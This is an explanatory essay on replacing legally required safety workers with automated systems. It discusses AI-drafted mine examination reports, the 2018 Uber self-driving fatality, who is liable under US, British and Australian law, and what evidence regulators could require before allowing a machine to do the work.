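If the examiner visits all 40 places, dictates what they find and reads the AI system's write-up, the decision is plainly theirs. This could make the mine safer by leaving the examiner more time to look and less paperwork. But the mine might use the saved time to assign more places. The examiner now has an average of four and a half minutes for each place in the three-hour window, including the walk, and would have just over two if the mine assigned 80.

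The hardest case is an examiner who walks the mine with the finished draft on a tablet. They can see the conditions for themselves, but reading "no hazards found" may discourage them from looking for any. The examiner should record their own findings at each place before seeing the draft. The system could then point out disagreements, such as coal dust in a camera image that the examiner didn't mention. If either the examiner or the system reports a hazard, the mine should treat the place as hazardous until someone has checked. It should also keep both versions so that a manager can't quietly delete the less favorable one.

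The examiner also needs to know how the system fails, for instance that its cameras can't judge whether a roof is sound, and needs the power to close an area without a manager's consent. The federal Mine Act gives the examiner some protection by forbidding employers to punish miners for safety complaints. However, it doesn't prevent managers from ignoring what examiners report, as they often did at Upper Big Branch.

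### Is signing without checking a lie?

Lying is usually defined as saying something you believe is false in order to deceive someone, so whether signing without checking is a lie depends on the statement being signed. If the report reads "I examined these places and found no hazards", an examiner who signs it without leaving the office is lying, even if the mine is safe, because the claim to have examined it is false.

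If the report reads only "no hazards present", the examiner may sincerely believe it because the AI system is usually right, and in that case they aren't lying about the mine. But miners who see a certified examiner's signature will assume that the examiner looked. An examiner who didn't look, and who knows about this assumption and relies on it, is deceiving the miners, whether or not it counts as a lie.

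An examiner might also not care whether the report is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished this indifference from lying, since a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Indifference can be just as dangerous in a mine, because the examiner won't notice when the draft is wrong.

An examiner who stays in the office breaches their duty to examine the mine, even if they openly write "I did not check". If they instead sign a false claim to have checked, they also lie, which makes the breach worse because it stops others from sending someone else to look. Under the Mine Act, knowingly making a false statement in a required record is also a crime.

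The same reasoning applies to a doctor who signs denials in bulk. If the doctor believes the coverage policy is right, calling the care "not medically necessary" isn't a lie. But a patient will reasonably take a doctor's signature to mean a doctor considered the case. Cigna couldn't defend the practice by saying that everyone in the industry knows what such signatures mean, because the patients who receive the letters don't.

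An employer can make honest signing nearly impossible by assigning more cases than anyone could check. A reviewer who signs under that pressure is less to blame than one who signs out of laziness, but should still refuse if miners could die as a result. Clearer forms would help both reviewers. The form could have the examiner mark each place as "I examined this myself" or "system reading only, not examined", instead of signing once for the whole report. An examiner who ran out of time could then say which places were not examined, and the foreman would know where to send someone before the shift starts.

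## Who answers for harm when a machine has replaced the person?

An examiner who knowingly signs a false report commits a crime, but a gas sensor that gives a false reading does not. If miners die because of that reading, anyone seeking accountability has to look to the people and companies responsible for the sensor.

Answering for harm can mean three things. *Compensation* is money for injured people or their families. *Regulatory penalties*, such as fines and suspended licences, punish breaches of safety rules, even when nobody was hurt. *Criminal guilt* can fall on a person or a company, and for serious offences it usually requires proof of fault. Replacing the person with a machine affects each differently.

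### With a driver and without one

Suppose a mine's haul truck hits a visiting delivery driver. If a mine employee was driving carelessly, the visitor can claim from the mine, because employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work. The truck's maker may have to pay if it designed the brakes badly. Prosecutors could charge the truck driver, or a manager who told the driver to ignore a brake warning.

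If software was driving the truck, no employee was careless at the wheel, so the visitor has to show that the mine was careless in how it chose, set up or supervised the truck, or that the truck or its software was defective. The mine, the truck's maker and the software supplier hold most of the evidence.

| | A person drives | Software drives |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for an injured mine worker | Workers' compensation insurance pays, whoever was at fault | The same |
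| Compensation for a visitor | The mine pays if its driver was careless | The visitor must trace the harm to a careless company or a defective product |
| Regulatory penalty | The mine pays if it broke a rule | The same, if the rule still applies |
| Criminal guilt | The driver, a manager or a company | A manager or a company, if prosecutors can prove fault |

Lawmakers can solve the visitor's problem by making one party pay first. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. New EU rules, for products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. A mine and its supplier can also agree by contract how to divide the cost.

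They can't split criminal guilt by contract, and it is much harder to prove against a company than against a driver.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

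The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

1. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist at different moments, and never correctly predicted her path.
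2. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Avoiding one would have taken harder braking than Uber let the software use, so it waited a second for Vasquez to take over.
3. It still didn't brake hard after that second, because Uber had designed it not to make an emergency stop merely to soften a crash.
4. Vasquez looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

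The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking. Uber had set this to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez could probably have prevented the death too. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her account was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers said she was reading a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another, according to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

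Uber had made such a lapse more likely. About five months earlier it had started sending out test cars with one employee instead of two. It had no dedicated safety manager. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash. Uber also knew that safety drivers broke its phone rule, because it had already caught 18 others doing so in less than a year.

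The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. These findings don't assign blame, and federal law bars the use of the NTSB's reports in lawsuits for damages.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog SF's *Uber’s Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). Arizona's governor stopped the company from testing in the state. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to another county's attorney. Polk (2019) replied, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, and sent Vasquez's case back to the local prosecutors.

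Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It later sold the self-driving business to Aurora, the driverless-truck company. Uber had paid the family, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

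### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even though they had little control over it. Elish called this a *moral crumple zone* because blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

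One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the flying to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. They reacted wrongly and stalled the aircraft. News reports focused on their confusion, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failed takeover can only count as the pilot's failure.

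Elish gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong, and inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly immediately after a widely reported accident.

Elish's argument is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often people are blamed unfairly. Courts also don't always hold the operator responsible. The jury in the Lac-Mégantic case acquitted the train's only crew member of criminal negligence.

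Tempe fits the idea only partly. Vasquez had enough control to save Herzberg by watching the road, so blaming her wasn't a mistake. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, but that is a poor excuse for streaming a show, even if it would be a good one for a wandering mind. The stronger complaint is that only she was punished. Her guilt doesn't reduce Uber's blame for deciding to leave her alone and unchecked.

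### Does a named person make a firm careful?

Supporters of personal liability say that a company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, while a manager can't pass on a prison sentence. Suppose a mine can save $2 million by postponing a repair, but the delay creates a 1 percent chance of a death that would cost the company $20 million. The expected cost of the delay is only $200,000, so the company profits by postponing. A manager who might go to prison for the death still has a reason to insist on the repair.

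This is a good argument for naming the person who controls the repair budget, but not for naming the worker beside the machine. Vasquez faced the threat of prosecution on every shift, but that didn't make Uber keep a second employee in the car. It may even have made the company more comfortable relying on her.

Fear of punishment can also make people hide problems, as managers did at Upper Big Branch. Personal liability therefore works better when the law also requires people to disclose hazards and protects those who report them.

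### Penalties without proof of fault

Under American mining law, the operator of a mine (the company that runs it) owes a civil penalty if the mine breaks a mandatory safety standard, even if nobody was at fault. The amount depends partly on negligence, the seriousness of the violation, and the company's size and record. In 2025 the maximum was about $90,000 for an ordinary violation and about $332,000 for a flagrant one. Managers who knowingly allow a violation can face personal penalties too. Ordinary miners are nearly the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because they face a civil penalty only for breaking the rules on smoking.

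This approach works well with automation because the operator is liable whether a person or software caused the violation. But the operator is liable for violating a standard, not for causing harm. If MSHA let a mine replace its examiner with sensors but set no new requirement, missing a hazard might not be a violation. Permission to use a machine should therefore state what the machine has to detect.

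Negligence is also harder to judge when a sensor replaces the examiner. An examiner acts on the company's behalf, so the examiner's carelessness counts as the company's. A sensor can't be careless, so the company could face a smaller penalty for missing the same gas unless MSHA looks at who chose, placed and maintained the sensor. The law covers contractors who provide services at a mine, but it is unclear whether it also covers a supplier that only sends software updates from another state.

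### Industrial manslaughter

By the end of 2024, every Australian state and territory had an industrial manslaughter offence or an equivalent. It typically applies to businesses and their senior officers when serious failures in their safety duties cause a death. Queensland extended its offence to mines in 2020. In New South Wales, an individual can be imprisoned for up to 25 years and a company can be fined up to A$20 million.

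The first company convicted under Queensland's law was Brisbane Auto Recycling, which was fined A$3 million in 2020 after an unlicensed worker reversed a forklift into a colleague. The company had no proper system for keeping vehicles and people apart, a failure that would have been just as criminal if the forklift had been driverless.

Guilt is easier to prove in a small firm, where the directors see the work every day, than in a mining company whose trucks depend on a supplier, a control room and a distant head office. The wording of the offence also matters. Western Australia, where driverless trucks are most common, requires proof that the accused knew their conduct was likely to cause death or serious harm. A manager who never learned how the trucks detect people might escape that charge, though not necessarily lesser ones. In New South Wales gross negligence is enough, so a manager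 could be guilty for failing to find out. The New South Wales rule suits automation better because it gives managers no reason to stay ignorant.

### Britain's authorised company

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) was written to move responsibility away from the person in the driving seat, who generally commits no offence arising from how an authorised car drives itself. As the *user-in-charge*, they don't have to watch the road but must stay awake, fit to drive and able to take over when the car signals. They are still responsible for things such as insurance, secure loads and children's seat belts, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024).

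An *authorised self-driving entity*, normally a company, is responsible for the driving. The government can fine it, order it to correct a problem or compensate people, or suspend the car's authorisation. If the car does not need anyone in charge on board, a separately licensed operator must oversee it and handle maintenance and insurance.

The most distinctive crimes that the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates for these companies concern information. Under section 24, a company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety. Section 25 creates a more serious offence if someone is killed or badly hurt and honest information would have revealed a heightened risk of that kind of incident. The government may also require the company to nominate an individual responsible for the information, but under section 15 that person must consent.

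These offences suit learning software well because a company can always be truthful about what it knows, even though it may be unable to predict everything its cars will do. But a company that honestly reports a dangerous fault has committed no information offence, so the public depends on the government to act on the report. A company might also avoid running a test whose result it would have to disclose, unless the regulations require the test.

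Most of the scheme isn't operating yet. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. The government can't authorise any car until its safety principles take effect, and it published a draft only in June 2026. The consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), leaves it to other rules to ensure that the car hands control back to the user-in-charge safely. Those rules will matter because a person who hasn't been watching the road could easily become a moral crumple zone if the car hands over too late.

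A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened in May 2026, but no operator had completed even its first stage in London by early September (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). Uber and the self-driving company Wayve instead started carrying paying passengers there on September 3 under ordinary private hire licences. A licensed driver sits at the wheel, ready to intervene, and stays legally responsible for the whole journey even while the software drives, which is very close to the job Vasquez had. Fully driverless passenger services had still not launched in the city by October (London Assembly Transport Committee, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026).

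### Does liability require a human in the task?

Somebody can be liable for harm even when a machine did the work. An insurer can compensate the victim, a company can pay the penalty, and a manager can be guilty of a decision made in an office months earlier. Uber's weak oversight would have been no less blameworthy if the car that killed Herzberg had been empty. The need for somebody to be liable, which is one argument for reserved tasks, therefore doesn't mean that a person has to do the work.

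A prosecutor might answer that corporate guilt of this kind is rarely proved in practice. A camera filmed Vasquez looking away from the road. Many people at Uber contributed to the company's failures, and the only prosecutor who formally reviewed its conduct found no case. With nobody in the car, perhaps nobody would have been convicted, which is a real drawback of removing the person. But putting someone in a car to give prosecutors an easy defendant would be unfair to that person and would reduce the pressure on the company. Laws that make it easier to prove a company's guilt deal with the problem more directly.

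Sometimes nobody will be at fault for the harm, leaving a responsibility gap. This happens with people too, such as when a careful driver's tyre bursts. The victim should still receive compensation, but convicting whoever was closest to the accident wouldn't make the outcome more just.

Having Vasquez in the car was still worthwhile because she could have braked. A regulator should judge the need for a safety driver by whether the driver could prevent a crash.

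### What an office holder must control

It makes more sense to make the person in an accountable office liable than a worker beside the machine, because the officeholder can change how the whole system runs. But having someone in that office can't replace the worker's chance to notice a hazard and stop it.

It is fair to blame the person who is legally answerable for a risk only if they have real power over it. Uber gave its head of operations a safety manager's duties, although this person had no experience in safety management. Suppose Arizona had made this person legally answerable for the test cars. It would have been fair to blame them for using only one employee per car if they could have refused to run cars that way, and for leaving recordings unwatched if they had enough staff to watch them.

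Uber hadn't designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, but its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people doing so. Someone responsible for safety should have asked the drivers what they were seeing and the engineers whether the software could handle it. It would be less fair to blame that person for a programming error that only the engineers could have found.

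A mine manager faces a similar problem when a supplier updates the software in driverless trucks. The manager needs to know what the update changes, have people who can test it, and be able to reject it or stop the trucks without permission from head office. If the supplier can install updates without the manager's agreement, somebody at the supplier should answer for those updates. British law similarly divides responsibility between the company that answers for how a self-driving car drives and the operator that looks after it.

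Agreeing to take the post means little if refusing means losing one's job. Before anyone is hurt, a regulator can check whether the holder's powers are real by asking when the holder last stopped the machines or rejected an update, and what happened to the holder afterwards. A holder who has never done either may not have needed to. But if the holder needs a production manager's approval to do so, the production manager should be the one who answers for the harm.

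## Who should decide that a machine may replace the person, and on what proof?

A mine manager may have the power to reject a software update, but can't decide alone that a sensor will replace the examiner, because the law requires an examiner. Someone has to change the law, grant an exception, or find that the existing words already allow the machine. Employers and unions can also settle some questions between themselves. In the United States the main routes are:

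| Route | Who gets a say | How hard it is to reverse | What its supporters must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Whomever legislators choose to hear | Very hard, since it takes another statute | Nothing, if they have the votes |
| New regulation | Anyone who comments | Slow, and courts can review the reasons | A reasoned case and, in mining, no loss of protection |
| Waiver | Usually anyone who comments | Easy, since it expires or the regulator can end it | That the replacement meets the agency's safety test |
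| Petition to modify a mine standard | The mine, its miners' representative and other interested parties | Fairly easy, since it covers one mine | At least the same protection "at all times" |
| Reinterpretation | Often only the company that asked | Easy, since a new letter or a court can undo it | That the words can bear the new meaning |
| Collective bargaining | The employer and the union | Depends on the next contract | Nothing to outsiders |

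Who should decide depends on why the law requires a person. If the reason is respect for someone whose benefits are at stake, no accuracy test can settle the matter, and elected legislators should decide. If the reason is that somebody has to detect gas, a regulator with engineers is better placed to decide than Congress and can correct a mistake sooner.

Reinterpreting a rule is more suitable when it requires a person by accident than when it does so deliberately, because the people a deliberate requirement protects may hear about the change only afterwards. MSHA's informal view that a remote operator "attends" a haul truck may be sensible, but it has this weakness. A union contract can't excuse a mine from a federal examination, but it can require more people than the law does.

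New mining regulations go through an unusually open process. Under the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining*, MSHA must publish its proposal, take comments for 30 days, and hold a public hearing if an objector asks for one. Anyone the final rule may harm then has 60 days to challenge it in court. The court normally won't consider an objection that nobody raised with MSHA first.

### The ban on reducing protection

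The Mine Act bans replacing a standard with a less protective one, however much the change would improve efficiency. But the ban doesn't prevent every change, because MSHA can argue that a new rule leaves miners at least as safe.

MSHA failed to do this when it let operators of metal and nonmetal mines examine workplaces as miners began work. In the D.C. Circuit's *United Steel v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (2019), the agency said that miners would hear about hazards before being exposed to them. The court noted that the amended rule required a warning only once someone had found the hazard, which might be after work had started. The year before the amendment, MSHA had found that late examinations could expose miners to danger, and it didn't explain why it had changed its mind.

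MSHA's lawyers made a better argument, that an examiner who walks just ahead of the miners sees the mine as it is, while one who came earlier may miss a later change. The court refused to consider this argument because MSHA hadn't given it when it made the rule, so the court never decided which timing is safer.

A 1997 decision by the same court is more encouraging for automation. As Judge Gregory Katsas later recalled in a partial dissent, the court upheld a rule allowing less frequent inspections of mine fans that had automatic monitoring. It deferred to MSHA's view of the "net safety effects". So MSHA can replace some human inspections with a machine if it explains why miners will be at least as safe overall.

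The test for a petition is stricter. A mine's operator or its miners' representative can ask MSHA to change how a safety standard applies at that mine, on the ground either that another method would give the same protection or that the standard makes the mine less safe. The D.C. Circuit explained in 2016 that on either ground MSHA first asks whether the alternative achieves the standard's safety goals at least as well, and only then weighs the wider effects on the mine.

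The first step can block a change that would save lives. Suppose a standard requires someone to walk beside a conveyor belt every shift to look for fires. Accidents on the walk cause an expected 0.05 deaths a year, and fires that the walker misses cause 0.02. Heat sensors would end the walks but miss slightly more fires, causing 0.03 deaths. Expected deaths would fall from 0.07 to 0.03 a year, yet the petition would fail because the sensors would allow more deaths from fire.

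The miners' union once argued for an even stricter reading that would require the alternative to produce the same specific physical result. The court observed, in an opinion reproduced by the legal website Justia, that few petitions could then succeed and that the reading might automatically rule out changes very likely to make miners safer.

The first step keeps a mine from using doubtful gains elsewhere to excuse the loss of one protection after another. But a gain is easier to verify when it comes from no longer sending someone into danger, since injury records show what happened to the people who did the task. Congress could reasonably allow an exception for that case.

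### A petition in practice

Coal mines need accurate maps to avoid digging into old workings full of water or gas. Modern surveying instruments are electronic, and none sold in the United States is approved by the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) for gassy areas. Mines began petitioning to use unapproved instruments in 2008. According to MSHA's *Electronic Surveying Equipment in Underground Mines* (2025), the agency did not grant those petitions, and two rounds of litigation followed, ending in 2018 with agreed conditions. In July 2025, after granting many similar petitions, MSHA proposed a general rule to replace them.

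Petitions moved faster once the conditions were settled. Panther Creek Mining applied in October 2022 for its mine in West Virginia and received a decision five months later. The Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Petition Docket No. M-2022-024-C* (2023) records that investigators visited the mine before the agency granted the petition. The mine must keep a logbook for the instruments, have them examined weekly, and switch them off if methane reaches 1 percent. Panther Creek also proposed that a surveyor working alone carry two methane detectors, whereas in a crew of two the second person would monitor the gas.

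A certified person still had to examine areas before surveying began. Some petitions even replace a machine with a person, such as one in the Federal Register (1999) that let a mine use hand-held gas detectors instead of monitors mounted on its tractors.

The process also gives miners less of a voice where they have no union. The Panther Creek decision affected all the underground miners at a mine with 103 employees, but they had no representative. The mine posted the petition on a notice board. MSHA could improve the process by asking miners without a representative to choose one.

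### Three million miles without an accident

Suppose a driverless train has run *n* miles without an accident. If accidents happen at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of such a clean record is *e*^(−*rn*). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

Showing that the accident rate is below one per million miles therefore takes 3 million accident-free miles, and showing that it is below one per 100 million takes 300 million. A railroad that ran a million driverless miles a year would need three years for the first and 300 years for the second. A single accident would raise the first requirement to about 4.7 million miles.

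For some rail work the numbers are even larger. In ASLRRA's *Certification of Signal Employees* (2026), four rail associations put accidents caused by signals on main tracks at less than one per 267 million train-miles. Showing that a new way of maintaining signals stayed below that rate would take about 800 million train-miles without such an accident.

A system exactly as safe as the old one would have only a 5 percent chance of passing this test by completing those 800 million miles without an accident. To have an 80 percent chance, it would need to be about 13 times safer.

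The formula also applies only if conditions and the machine stay the same, so a new route or a major software update can make the earlier miles less relevant. A regulator who accepts only accident statistics as proof of safety against rare disasters will therefore in effect refuse every application.

### What else can count as evidence

Near misses are more common than accidents, so there are enough of them to compare machines with people sooner. Suppose crewed trains pass a stop signal once every 100,000 miles. At the same rate, driverless trains would do so about 30 times in 3 million miles, so a record of 10 would be strong evidence that their rate is lower.

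Fewer near misses on automated trains mean fewer accidents only if about the same share of near misses leads to an accident as on trains with drivers. An automated train that rarely passes a stop signal but can't recognise a person on the track could have fewer near misses and still kill more people. Both kinds of train also need the same recording equipment for the comparison. New South Wales already has some of the necessary data, because mines there must report any loss of control of heavy machinery that runs remotely or by itself.

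Running the machine and the person side by side can reveal how much the person misses, which regulators usually don't know. Suppose both inspect the same track for cracks on the same day, and neither is given the other's results. The machine finds 90 cracks, the inspector finds 80, and 72 are on both lists.

1. The machine found 72 of the inspector's 80 cracks, so it detects about 90 percent.
2. The inspector found 72 of the machine's 90, so a person detects about 80 percent.
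3. The estimated total is 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100 cracks. The two lists contain 98 different cracks, so about two escaped both.

This works only if the machine and the inspector miss cracks independently. If the same cracks are hard for both to find, more than two escaped, and both estimated detection rates are too high. Planting faults of known difficulty would help to check for this. The comparison also has to cover one kind of fault at a time.

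A staged trial limits the damage if the machine turns out to be worse. A coal mine could first run sensors alongside full examinations, then get permission for examiners to skip the lowest-risk places on some shifts, and extend this only if the results remain good. The mine should decide in advance what result would end the trial, because a company that has already paid for the sensors will be tempted to explain away a bad month. The FRA's track waiver has a similar stopping rule, which restores the old inspections when defect rates get too high.

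### Who has to prove it?

An applicant should normally bear the burden of proof, because it holds the data, profits from the change and chooses when to apply. But when neither side has good data, whoever bears the burden loses. In the dispute over train crews, neither side had statistics.

It would be fairer to ask each side for the evidence it can provide. The applicant can list each thing the person does and show what will replace it. The regulator can publish how many people get hurt doing the required task. A short trial that the regulator can stop at any time should need less proof than a permanent change.

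The same problem arose in 2026 over certificates for two groups of rail workers. Dispatchers authorise train movements, and signal employees install and repair the equipment that keeps trains apart. In May 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued two rules requiring railroads to certify these workers under programmes it would approve. Two years later it proposed to rescind both rules. The FRA (2026) estimated that certifying signal employees would cost $9.4 million over ten years and bring $2.9 million in benefits. It did not put a dollar value on some possible benefits, such as less environmental damage and fewer train delays.

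The rail associations argue that the signal rule solves no real problem. They counted five signal-caused accidents on main tracks in three years, and say that more than 95 percent of signal-caused accidents happen in yards or on industrial track, at an average of 5 mph. Other regulations already require training. Small railroads often share contractors, so dozens of railroads might have to certify the same worker. The associations also think the FRA underestimated the cost, because it allowed 17 minutes a year to monitor each employee and they expect four hours.

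Unions reply that most of these complaints concern paperwork, not whether certification makes railroads safer. TTD's *FRA Should Reverse Efforts to Gut Certification Standards*, a statement from a federation of transport unions, argues that one preventable collision could cost far more than the programme. Progressive Railroading's *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements* (2026) reports that 35 members of Congress from both parties made a similar argument in July. They noted that the two rules' estimated costs exceed their benefits by less than $2 million a year, while the largest railroads earned $23.8 billion in 2024. These figures show that railroads can afford the rules, but they don't measure whether the rules improve safety.

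The accident record is better evidence here than it was for train crews, because almost all of it covers workers who had training but no federal certificate. It suggests that the existing training is good, but it doesn't show that untrained workers or software would do as well.

Whether the signal rule is worth its cost depends on disasters too rare to appear in the record. Certification would cover the $6.5 million gap by preventing a $100 million disaster only if it lowered the chance of one in a given decade by 6.5 percentage points, which seems optimistic. For a $1 billion disaster, it would need to lower the chance by only 0.65 points, and no available data could confirm or rule out a reduction that small. The FRA's position is reasonable on these numbers, but a regulator that put more weight on very rare disasters could reasonably keep the rule.

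Certification concerns which people may do the work, not whether a machine may do it. But the American Train Dispatchers Association (2026) argues that federal oversight should grow as railroads rely more on computerised dispatching. One good reason is that regulators could test dispatching software against an approved list of what a dispatcher must know. The FRA could publish such a list even if it stopped requiring certificates.

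### Safety rules and jobs

Certification doesn't set how many workers a railroad needs, although it can make them harder to replace, so employers' frequent charge that unions defend safety rules to protect jobs is weak in this case. Regulators can also have motives unrelated to safety. In Progressive Railroading's *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says* (2025), the FRA's Drew Feeley said that the agency had to remove ten regulations for each new one without compromising safety. An agency with that target has a reason to drop even a rule that improves safety slightly.

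One way to separate concerns about jobs from concerns about safety is to resolve the question of jobs first. If a railroad guaranteed every affected worker's pay and the union still objected on safety grounds, the objection would be harder to dismiss as self-interest. But a union might also give up a sound safety objection in return for a generous offer, so a deal about money doesn't settle whether the machine is safe.

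Australian law gives workers some right to see that evidence. When the employer at Goonyella Riverside, a Queensland coal mine, decided to introduce driverless trucks, the union went to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. According to *NSW worker-protection guideline* (Phillips, Pearce and colleagues, 2020), the Commission ruled that because the employer had claimed the trucks would improve safety, it had to share the information behind that claim, including the trucks' safety features, the data available for managing safety, and the arrangements for the zones where the trucks would run.

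Under the ruling, the employer didn't have to disclose the details of any review of its safety management system or provide information for a debate about whether to introduce the trucks at all. The ruling was under appeal in November 2020, so it may not be final.

The first half of the ruling is a good principle, since a company that uses safety claims to win support should let the people at risk check them. But workers who see the evidence only after the decision can do little more than adjust the details. An employer may be entitled to make the final choice, but it should hear from the people who will work beside the trucks before it commits the money.

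Consultation can have legal force even when employees have no veto. In 2021 the Commission found that a vaccination requirement at BHP's Mt Arthur coal mine was not a reasonable direction, mainly because the company hadn't consulted its employees properly. Ai Group, an employers' association, noted that BHP would otherwise have had a strong case.

Workers also need to keep their bargaining rights when their work moves. Mining Monthly's *Disagreement at FWC over status of autonomous truck crew at Goonyella* reports a ruling that the coal industry's minimum pay and conditions could cover a controller in a control room. BHP got permission to appeal the ruling. If such rules covered only people in the pit, a mine could weaken its union by automating, even if it kept everyone employed.

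Workers should get their share of the gains, such as retraining or money for those who leave, whether or not they endorse the machine. If their share depended on their support, they would have a reason to keep quiet about the machine's faults.

### While the old rule stands

A company with a better machine still has to obey the old rule until the change takes effect, which for a mine can be some time after it wins its petition. Under a federal rule reproduced by J. J. Keller (2025), the decision generally doesn't take effect until the time for appeals has passed. For example, the coal company Clinchfield argued that a limit on air speed let methane build up, and MSHA granted its petition in September 1988. The union asked for a hearing, which was scheduled for November 1989, according to FMSHRC, the commission that reviews mine-safety cases.

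If the required task puts someone in immediate danger, the mine can stop work in that area until it is safe. The mine loses production, but it doesn't have to break the law or risk the examiner's life.

In most other cases a company can use the machine right away, alongside the person. This is an open trial if the workers and the regulator know about it, the person still does the whole task, and the company keeps the bad results as well as the good ones. Applying for a waiver is similarly open. Quiet substitution means relying on the machine while letting others believe that the person still does the job. An examiner who stayed in an office and signed the AI system's report would be doing this.

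Secretly replacing a legally required person with a machine is wrong even if the machine does the job better. Miners can't watch for a machine's weaknesses if they don't know it is in use. The records also show the person doing the machine's work, as they do when a doctor signs insurance denials in bulk. And a company that keeps paying for the required person loses business to one that secretly doesn't.

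It is sometimes unclear whether a rule allows a substitution. The coal company Consol was required to have a methane warning that certain workers could see, but it arranged for someone to tell the operator instead. According to FMSHRC, the first judge to hear the case considered this equivalent protection and found that Consol had complied. But Consol had declined to file a petition, so it had to defend its method under the wording of the old standard. The government also tried to add the more serious charge of unwarrantable failure. A company that isn't sure what a rule allows should ask before relying on its own reading.

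Regulators can make the old rule's status unclear too. Since March 2025 the FRA has said it won't penalise railroads for missing the deadlines to certify signal employees, and it has stopped reviewing the railroads' certification programmes. A railroad that relies on this isn't deceiving anyone, because the FRA announced it publicly. But the railroad still has to make sure its signal workers are competent, and the pause in enforcement doesn't permit it to replace them with software.

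The best excuse for quietly replacing a person with a machine is that regulators are slow. Mines waited ten years for workable conditions on surveying instruments. Using the machine alongside the person avoids much of the harm from such delays, but it doesn't help when the danger comes from sending the person at all. In those cases the regulator should have to answer by a fixed date, as the FRA normally does within 120 days on requests for one-person crews. If the regulator needs longer, it could allow a small trial in the meantime, which the miners' representative could ask to halt.
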